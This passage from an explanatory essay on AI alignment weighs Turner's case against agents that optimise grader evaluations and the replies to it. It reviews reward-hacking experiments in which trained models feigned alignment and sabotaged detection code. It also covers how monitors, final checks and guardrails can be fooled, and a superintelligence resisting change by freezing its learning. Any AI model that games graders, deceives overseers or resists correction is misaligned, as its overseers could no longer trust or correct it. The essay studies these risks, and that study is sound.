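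The code surprised Shah because it looked like the kind of ordinary planner Turner had been criticising. Turner replied that a grader-optimiser's training would have rewarded different things, so its learned model would produce different plans, such as studying the scorer's code. Shah answered that the difference then comes from the agent's training history, which Turner had left out when comparing the two designs. Shah's criticism is fair, because both agents run the same steps in the loop.

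### Shah's case that values can go wrong too

Shah had made a broader objection in the discussion under Turner's essay *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. He argued that any capable AI has to be very selective about its plans, and that the outcome is bad if it selects for the wrong thing. An agent that aims at evaluations may trick the evaluator, while one with values of its own may not have the values its designers wanted. He said a designer has to compare these two risks, and that Turner had described only the first.

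The mother, for example, might raise a boy who values difficult challenges, and he would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Trainers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced it, and the agent would come to value pictures. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which led to diamonds at the time, and end up with an agent that fills the universe with clear quartz. That agent would be making quartz because it values quartz, not because it is trying to trick anyone.

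Turner replied that values can survive considerable damage. He imagined an agent with a value that controls all its decisions when the agent sees a particular QR code and has no effect otherwise. This value would hardly change the agent's long-term behaviour. Shah said that he was worried about a value directed at the wrong thing, not one with a piece missing, because the agent would then put all its intelligence into pursuing the wrong thing.

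In another of Turner's examples, one fanatic loves pink diamonds and another loves white ones, and both end up making diamonds. This shows that a small difference in values can be harmless, but whether it is depends on the difference. A designer who wanted white diamonds might get only pink ones, which illustrates Shah's point.

Turner had also said that real agents choose among a few plans, not all possible ones. Shah asked where those few plans come from. If they resemble plans that people have already tried, the agent is safer, but designers will eventually want new ones. If they come from some safe subset, someone has to specify that subset. If the agent's values select them, those values have to be right. And if nothing selects them strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

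According to Shah, one advantage of aiming at evaluations is that designers don't have to decide in advance what they want. An evaluator who isn't sure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give the highest grade to a plan that helps them find out.

### How good the training signal has to be

According to Shah, instilling the right values also requires accurate grading, because trainers who misjudge what an agent did will reinforce the wrong values. Trainers who could grade everything accurately would already have a robust grader, so the agent could safely aim at the grader's scores. Shah calls this argument loose and allows that instilling values might require only an 80% solution to the grading problem, while an agent that aims at scores might need a solution that is more than 99% complete.

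If that difference exists, it is most of what Turner needs for his argument. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, although that isn't the goal. Turner also thinks that accurate rewards matter mainly in the early and middle parts of training, when people can still understand what the AI is doing. By the end, a superintelligent AI that didn't want to change could set its own learning rate to zero.

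On this view, the grader only has to withstand a fairly weak optimiser, which is a much easier form of sense (c). But the values must stay right as the AI becomes more capable. Turner imagines Nate Soares of MIRI objecting that a smarter agent considers more options, which brings the original problem back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds will avoid becoming smarter in ways that would make it deceive itself. The AI therefore has its own alignment problem with its future self, which Turner expects it to solve.

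His main evidence comes from people. He cites a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain and found the stimulation intensely pleasurable as well. She spent whole days pressing the button, neglected her family, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. The brain's reward system can clearly be exploited, yet people whose brains learned from it usually care about their families and friends.

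This is good evidence that an exploitable training signal can produce values other than a desire for the signal, but weaker evidence that designers can produce the values they choose. Whatever values people develop count as human values, so human learning could hardly have failed to produce them, whereas designers need training to produce values they chose beforehand.

### How an agent decides and how it came to decide that way

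Charles Foster, who had given Turner feedback on his drafts, thought Turner and Shah were answering different questions. Turner was asking how an agent should make decisions, and Shah was asking how training would produce an agent that makes them that way. Shah's question applies to both designs, because an attempt to train a grader-optimiser could also produce an agent that wants something else.

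Foster concluded that designers who want a grader-optimiser need both a grader that no plan can exploit and an actor that aims at its grades, while designers who want an agent that values diamonds only need to give it the right aim. They don't have to define that aim precisely. In a 2017 experiment, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a definition of one, by having people compare clips of its attempts.

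Shah replied that two difficulties are not worse than one if solving the first also solves the second. He challenged Foster to find a way to instil values that would not also provide a robust grader. Foster suggested looking inside the network for the reasons behind a decision. Trainers could then reinforce good reasons even if the resulting plan was too complicated for them to judge. Shah said this would count as accurately evaluating the plan. Foster agreed that the better design wasn't obvious, although instilling values still seemed more promising to him.

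So both designs need people to check an agent's reasons, at least during training. Foster's remaining point is that a grader-optimiser would still need the check after training to restrain it, because it would mislead its grader if it could. This favours Turner, if training has instilled the right values.

### Brains that grade plans

Byrnes doubted that people work differently from grader-optimisers. In his view, a brain more or less chooses the plan that feels like the best idea, and that feeling is a grade. Turner at first disagreed strongly. Byrnes later said it is almost a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do, but that only some people, such as hedonists, think about how to get the feeling itself. Turner found nothing to dispute in this, so they agree that an agent may have a grader in its head as long as a high grade is not what it wants.

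Byrnes also thinks that removing the external grader only hides the conflict. Suppose an AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from its programmer's. The AI finds what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds, but the programmer thinks it has exploited a loophole. The programmer still doesn't get diamonds, even though no part of the AI is working against another.

Dai accepted that people are a good model for Turner's agents and found this worrying, because people search only a little yet fall into cults and destructive ideologies fairly often. An AI as capable as human society might have to search as much as all of society does, and it might also have more unfamiliar and dangerous ideas within reach. Turner answered that most victims of bad ideas had been misled by other people trying to persuade them. Dai replied that many such ideas come from people honestly trying to answer hard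 questions, and Turner said this made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed.

Dai's objection depends on quantities that nobody knows. If one idea in a billion is ruinous, an agent that considers a trillion ideas will encounter about a thousand ruinous ones, even though it is trying to avoid them. Reflection would have to catch nearly all of these.

### Formulations that bear optimisation

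John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wants to find criteria that are safe to optimise. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he explains why some researchers think alignment depends on basic questions, such as what it means for part of the world to optimise something. He calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its "True Name" if it still captures the concept under strong optimisation.

One of his examples is a device that leaks information by radio. Its engineers might require zero correlation between the leaked signal and the signal inside. Suppose the inside signal is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the signal was 0. A better criterion is mutual information, which measures how much one signal reveals about the other. Here it is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, no eavesdropper, however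 clever, could learn anything from the leak.

Every real device leaks a little, but this criterion also tolerates small errors. By a standard inequality, a leak of 0.0003 bits raises an eavesdropper's chance of guessing the signal by at most about one percentage point. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* considered the worry that Wentworth's plan needs a perfect proxy, and answered that the plan is to build systems that are on people's side and will help keep things on course, rather than to contain a hostile AI. That answer brings Wentworth's programme closer to Turner's.

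Turner is fairly confident that his own brain contains no True Name of his values. He expects that a search for whatever most strongly activates the part of him that cares about sweets would find an adversarial input rather than a future full of sweets. Some concepts do have formulations that withstand any search, as mutual information and proof checkers show, but nobody has found one for a good outcome, or even for a diamond as a neural network represents it.

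### What models learn from graders they can exploit

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. This supports Shah's warning that an agent can end up with the wrong values. But the reward had been correct throughout training, so more accurate grading of the same levels would not have helped.

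*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) tested what happens when the grader is faulty. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that indicated success.

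The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to programming scores. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in tasks where it acted on its own.

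These results favour Shah, since rewarding the wrong behaviour gave the model bad aims that reached far beyond the original exploit. They also fit Turner's view of reward as a chisel. Sabotaging a research project earns no marks on a programming test, so the model had not simply learned to want high scores. However, the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where they worked, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

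The same study tried a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training say that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission weakens the association. Two papers entitled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, October 2025; Wichers and colleagues, October 2025) had reported similar effects in models that learned from examples.

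Inoculation prompting provides the best experimental support for Turner's view. Changing the instructions left the grader just as exploitable, and the model exploited it just as much, but what else the model learned changed greatly. An exploitable grader therefore doesn't determine a model's aims by itself. The model still did not program honestly, though, and some of its other misbehaviour remained.

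In a later paper, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner encouraged a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the honest answers with the encouragement removed. The model then cheated more than it had before training. They suspect that the honest answers still contained reasoning about how to cheat. If so, a grader that judges only results can be right every time and still reinforce the wrong thoughts. This supports Foster's proposal to check reasons. Shah also counts checking reasons as part of accurate grading.

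*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), which Turner co-wrote, reverses the procedure. The model answers under instructions not to misbehave, and is then trained on those answers as if the instructions had allowed misbehaviour. This made it less likely to exploit flawed training signals, although the signals had not improved. The result supports the claim that designers can get better behaviour without a better grader, but the tasks were modest, and people could recognise the misbehaviour on them.

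Turner also predicted in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* that training would not produce grader-optimisers. Some evidence suggests otherwise. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of harmless exploits, such as filling an answer with the keywords a grader checked for. The models then preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also seemed to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

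One would expect evaluation-child to prefer ignorant graders. But a model could also pick up the habit of studying scorers because it helped in training, without wanting high scores for their own sake. Such a model would behave like evaluation-child on most tests, and these experiments don't distinguish between them.

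## What the obstacle implies for particular alignment proposals

Turner advised designers to give up every scheme that motivates an agent to get high scores from a grader. He exempted graders used only in training, because a reward can shape an agent without becoming what the agent wants. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* quotes Christiano's description of a two-step strategy, in which designers develop an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that has internalised it. Turner's objection applies if the finished system cares only about the objective's output.

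The proposals he exempts still need some robustness, since training is also a search for whatever scores well. In the table, sense (b) means that any possible plan with a high grade is guaranteed to be good, and sense (c) means that this guarantee covers every plan a specified optimiser can find.

| Proposal | What gets a grade | What searches for high grades | How hard it searches | Sense needed | If Turner is right |
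|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | Each action | The agent | As hard as it can, as long as it runs | (c), again after every gain in ability | Fails if actions are complex |
| Human or AI feedback | Outputs in training | The training process | Until training stops | (c) | Stands |
| Debate | Arguments | Both debaters | Until training stops, or indefinitely if they want to win | (c) | Fails if the debaters only want to win |
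| Recursive reward modelling | Outputs, judged by people with AI help | Training, at each level | Until training stops | (c) at each level | Stands |
| Amplification by imitation | Similarity to a slower system's answers | The training process | Weakly | (c), against the model's own questions | Stands |
| Indirect normativity | Plans | The AI | No stated limit | (b) | Fails if the AI maximises the verdict |
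| Guaranteed Safe AI | Outputs with proofs | The AI that produces them | As hard as it can | (b) for the proof checker, at least (c) for the specification and world model | Stands if the specification is exact |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Proposed actions | The agent it guards | As hard as that agent can | (c) | Fails if the agent only wants approval |

### Approval and idealised judges

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect their overseer to rate most highly. He argued that if such an agent turned out smarter than its overseer expected, it would merely be unable to use all its intelligence, and designers could fix this by experimenting. Turner expects the agent to use its spare intelligence to find actions that the overseer overrates.

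Turner thinks the problem should be manageable if the agent chooses from a small set of actions. But if an action can be a three-paragraph description in English, there are about as many possible actions as there were 300-word plans, and he expects a smart agent to find some that badly mislead the overseer. *MONA*'s one-step approval, the recent method most similar to this proposal, uses approval as a training signal and works best when steps are small.

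Indirect normativity replaces the overseer with idealised people, such as a simulated humanity that has had a very long time to reflect. Turner rejects any version in which the AI searches for the plan these people would rate highest. Dai's reply about the panel of graders applies here too, since an idealised judge could spend most of its time learning to protect itself before reading any plan.

Turner's objection does not apply to one version of indirect normativity. In this version, the AI works out which program a wise and altruistic branch of humanity would recommend, runs that program, and shuts itself off. It never searches for plans that would impress anyone. However, Turner gives this almost no chance of working in time. Nobody knows how to run such an idealisation, so in 2026 indirect normativity is still a thought experiment.

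### Feedback from people and models

Defenders of reinforcement learning from human feedback concede that enough optimisation will defeat any given reward model. But they argue that developers don't need unlimited optimisation against one model, because each round of new labels makes a little more optimisation safe. FAR.AI doubted in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that people could always keep up, because the system might exploit the reward model faster than they could correct it, or learn to trick them as well. Using a language model to produce the labels instead makes them cheaper, but they will then reflect that model's errors.

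Developers still use feedback to train their models. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, feedback generally improves behaviour but risks teaching a model to optimise for the wrong things. Turner's exemption therefore doesn't make training on feedback safe. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also tried to sabotage safety research.

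### Debate, recursive reward modelling and amplification

Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants on human feedback and then uses them to help people judge a more capable system. Debate gives the judge an opponent's objections instead. FAR.AI points out that both methods guard against tricks that would fool an unaided person, but not against an input that misleads the person and the AI helpers together.

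Neither method's proposers claimed to have ruled this out. By 2026 there were better theorems about debate, but they still assumed a judge who answers the smallest questions correctly.

Iterated amplification, another of Christiano's proposals, starts with a model that imitates people. Developers give the model more time and let it question copies of itself. They then train a new model to imitate the answers of this slower, more capable system, and repeat the process. Turner rejects a variant in which the trained agent wants high ratings from the amplified overseer, but his argument doesn't apply to imitation.

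FAR.AI also considers imitation safer, because the model asking the questions does better by avoiding any that would make its copies fail. But it may be unusually likely to find such questions by accident, since it shares its copies' weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread through the whole tree of questions. If each of 1,000 questions had an independent 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer would be 63%. FAR.AI connects this to "security amplification", the problem of building a system that is harder to attack than its parts. KataGo is a rough comparison, because its tree search amplifies its network in a similar way. Search defeated the first attack on KataGo but only partly protected it against the ring attack.

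### FAR.AI's estimates in 2023

FAR.AI's analysis calls the AI that developers intend to deploy the "main system" and any AI that helps to train or check it a "helper". It rated five approaches in March 2023 and described the ratings as subjective:

| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
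| Debate and recursive reward modelling | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first row differs from Turner's classification. He exempts a grader that only trains the agent, while FAR.AI rates the incentive as high because the helper's output is the training signal. Turner is asking what goals the finished agent has, whereas FAR.AI's question is whether the search will exploit the helper's errors. The evidence on reward models supports FAR.AI's answer to its question, so a designer needs to answer both.

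FAR.AI also estimated when adversarial robustness would be solved. It gave a 20% chance that this would happen before transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did), 45% that it would happen afterwards, and 35% that it never would. It counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, because an attacker could still trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade.

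The 45% reflects the money that would go into the problem once much of the economy depended on vulnerable systems, and the help that AI systems could give with the research. FAR.AI's precedent is cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades, but the encryption standard that the US adopted in 2001 is still believed to be secure. The 35% reflects the possibility that attacks and defences will go on improving together. These figures implied an 80% chance that the helpers used to align the first transformative systems would still be exploitable.

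Later research gives little reason to raise the 20%. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that progress has been slow even on toy problems and that language models have made the problems harder. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack, and cites earlier evidence that attacks improve predictably with more computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns against drawing strong conclusions from tests at a fixed amount of computing power, because attackers and defenders can both use more.

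Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has become more hopeful about the related problem of stopping people from misusing AI. In October 2024, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) called protection against jailbreaks "still far from a solved problem". *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a 2026 interview with him, describes him as fairly pessimistic until recently but now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, citing better monitoring of models' reasoning and internal states. FAR.AI's automated attacks could still get past the safeguards on Gemini and Grok in most areas for a few hundred dollars. His optimism concerns misuse by people, so it doesn't directly change the estimates about an AI that exploits its own graders.

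### Tolerating graders that can be fooled

FAR.AI preferred to look for alignment methods that would still work if some helpers were exploitable, though it said this approach needed more development. It compared the idea to limiting a program's permissions so that a flaw in it causes less damage.

One measure is to isolate any tool that developers use only to check the main system. The system should have no way to query the tool, and developers should not train on its results. Another measure is to use several kinds of check and treat failure on any one of them as a warning. If three checks each miss 20% of bad systems and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of bad systems will pass all three. But adversarial inputs often transfer from one model to another, so the checks may share blind spots, and if they share all of them, 20% will still pass. Gleave still recommended several layers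 of defence in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*.

A grader that supplies the training signal can't be isolated in this way. FAR.AI suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the current grader. A trick may then work on the grader once, as long as it doesn't work again. If retraining produces a very different system, that may also reveal that the earlier one had exploited the grader. This method requires repeated training, and people still have to notice the trick or correct the grader for some other reason. FAR.AI's remaining suggestion is to limit the optimisation itself, for example with quantilisers.

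### A final check and repeated attempts

A grader that developers use once, at the end of training, faces much less pressure than one that supplies the training signal. The main system can't try thousands of outputs on the grader and may not know what it tests for. But a system that understands its situation and has long-term aims might still expect a check and try to pass it.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an online essay from 2025, gives a numerical example. Developers have a list of training methods, and 10% of them produce an aligned AI. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones pass. If the developers train against the test, and a small change is enough to make any misaligned AI pass, an AI that passes is probably still only 10% likely to be aligned. If they instead save the test for the end and discard every AI that fails,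 an AI that passes is 50% likely to be aligned, because 9% of all attempts produce an aligned AI that passes and 9% produce a misaligned one that passes.

The advantage depends on the starting odds. If only 1% of methods work and aligned AIs are twice as likely to pass, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers should train on some tests and reserve others, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment.

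Developers reintroduce optimisation pressure on a check if they keep trying new systems until one passes. A check that wrongly passes 5% of bad systems has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one of 20 independent bad systems. If good systems are also among the candidates, one of them may pass first. In the essay's example, the AI that finally passes is 50% likely to be aligned, however many attempts it takes.

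That result requires the methods to succeed or fail independently, and a commenter on the essay objected that they probably don't. Suppose it is equally likely that none of the methods work and that 20% of them do. On average 10% still work, and an AI that passes on the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned. But if the developers keep trying until an AI passes, the chance that it is aligned falls to about 35%, because when no method works they continue until a misaligned AI passes by mistake.

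Developers also learn from each failure. FAR.AI expected laboratories to adjust the training of an expensive AI that failed a check and try again, rather than discard it. The attempts are then no longer random draws, and the process begins to resemble training against the check. A small number of attempts may be enough, since a member of FAR.AI's team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the ring attack and frequently beat another Go program.

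### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the fallible judge with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

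Proof checkers can withstand any search, so an actor would have to exploit the specification or the world model instead. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want. Level 4 uses formal logic but relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts in the physical world. These networks have the same weakness as one of Turner's diamond graders, a learned concept that a search could activate with something other than a diamond. Level 3 avoids this problem by using handwritten specifications for limited properties.

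They also exclude specifications that reward an AI without limit for improving the world. The AI can then satisfy its specification completely, and once it has, it has no reason to continue optimising. This prevents the worst cases of edge instantiation, but a plan that satisfies a flawed specification can still do harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.01% and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. But the error rate has to hold for the plans that the AI submits, and if the AI looks for the model's mistakes, its plans will run into more of them than an average plan would.

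They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that an AI could be dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that sufficiently accurate models must then be possible. That may be true, but designers would also need to obtain such a model in a form they could inspect. The proposal for human behaviour is to specify a set of things people might do and prove that the plan is safe for all of them. A larger set makes the proof more trustworthy but leaves fewer plans that anyone can prove safe.

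The main attempt to develop the approach has since become less ambitious. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme to show that AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, moved £18 million from training models to building tools for modelling and proof. It will start with cybersecurity, where exact specifications are easier to write. Ammann expects that as verification grows, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also funding ways for people to audit them.

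### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a grader with no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Most of its training data take the form "this person claimed X", and the truth of X is treated as one possible explanation for the claim, so the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Developers never reward it for what happens after it makes a prediction.

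As a guardrail, the system compares the odds of harm if an agent takes an action with the odds if it doesn't, and blocks the action if the difference is too large. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. They don't prove that both numbers are small, but argue it on the grounds that serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions, or very large ones, and that nothing in training rewards these.

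The theorem is mainly about whether the guardrail will deceive people. Turner's actor can succeed against an honest guardrail that makes mistakes, and the paper excludes honest mistakes, adversarial queries and the safety of agents built around the predictor from its guarantee. Bengio and colleagues also argue that, with enough computing power, the predictor will rarely be confident without good reason. Rare errors are still dangerous if an agent is looking for them, and wrongly judging a single ruinous plan safe could be enough to cause disaster. Because the guardrail is trained on a fixed dataset, it also can't learn from a plan that fooled it until its developers train a new version.

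TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Turner expected even a somewhat smarter grader to fail against an actor that wanted to fool it. The guardrail would be more likely to work on an agent that did not want to fool it.

No such guardrail exists yet. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for turning raw text into suitable training data but don't give a finished method. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that researchers in Montreal were still building the system.
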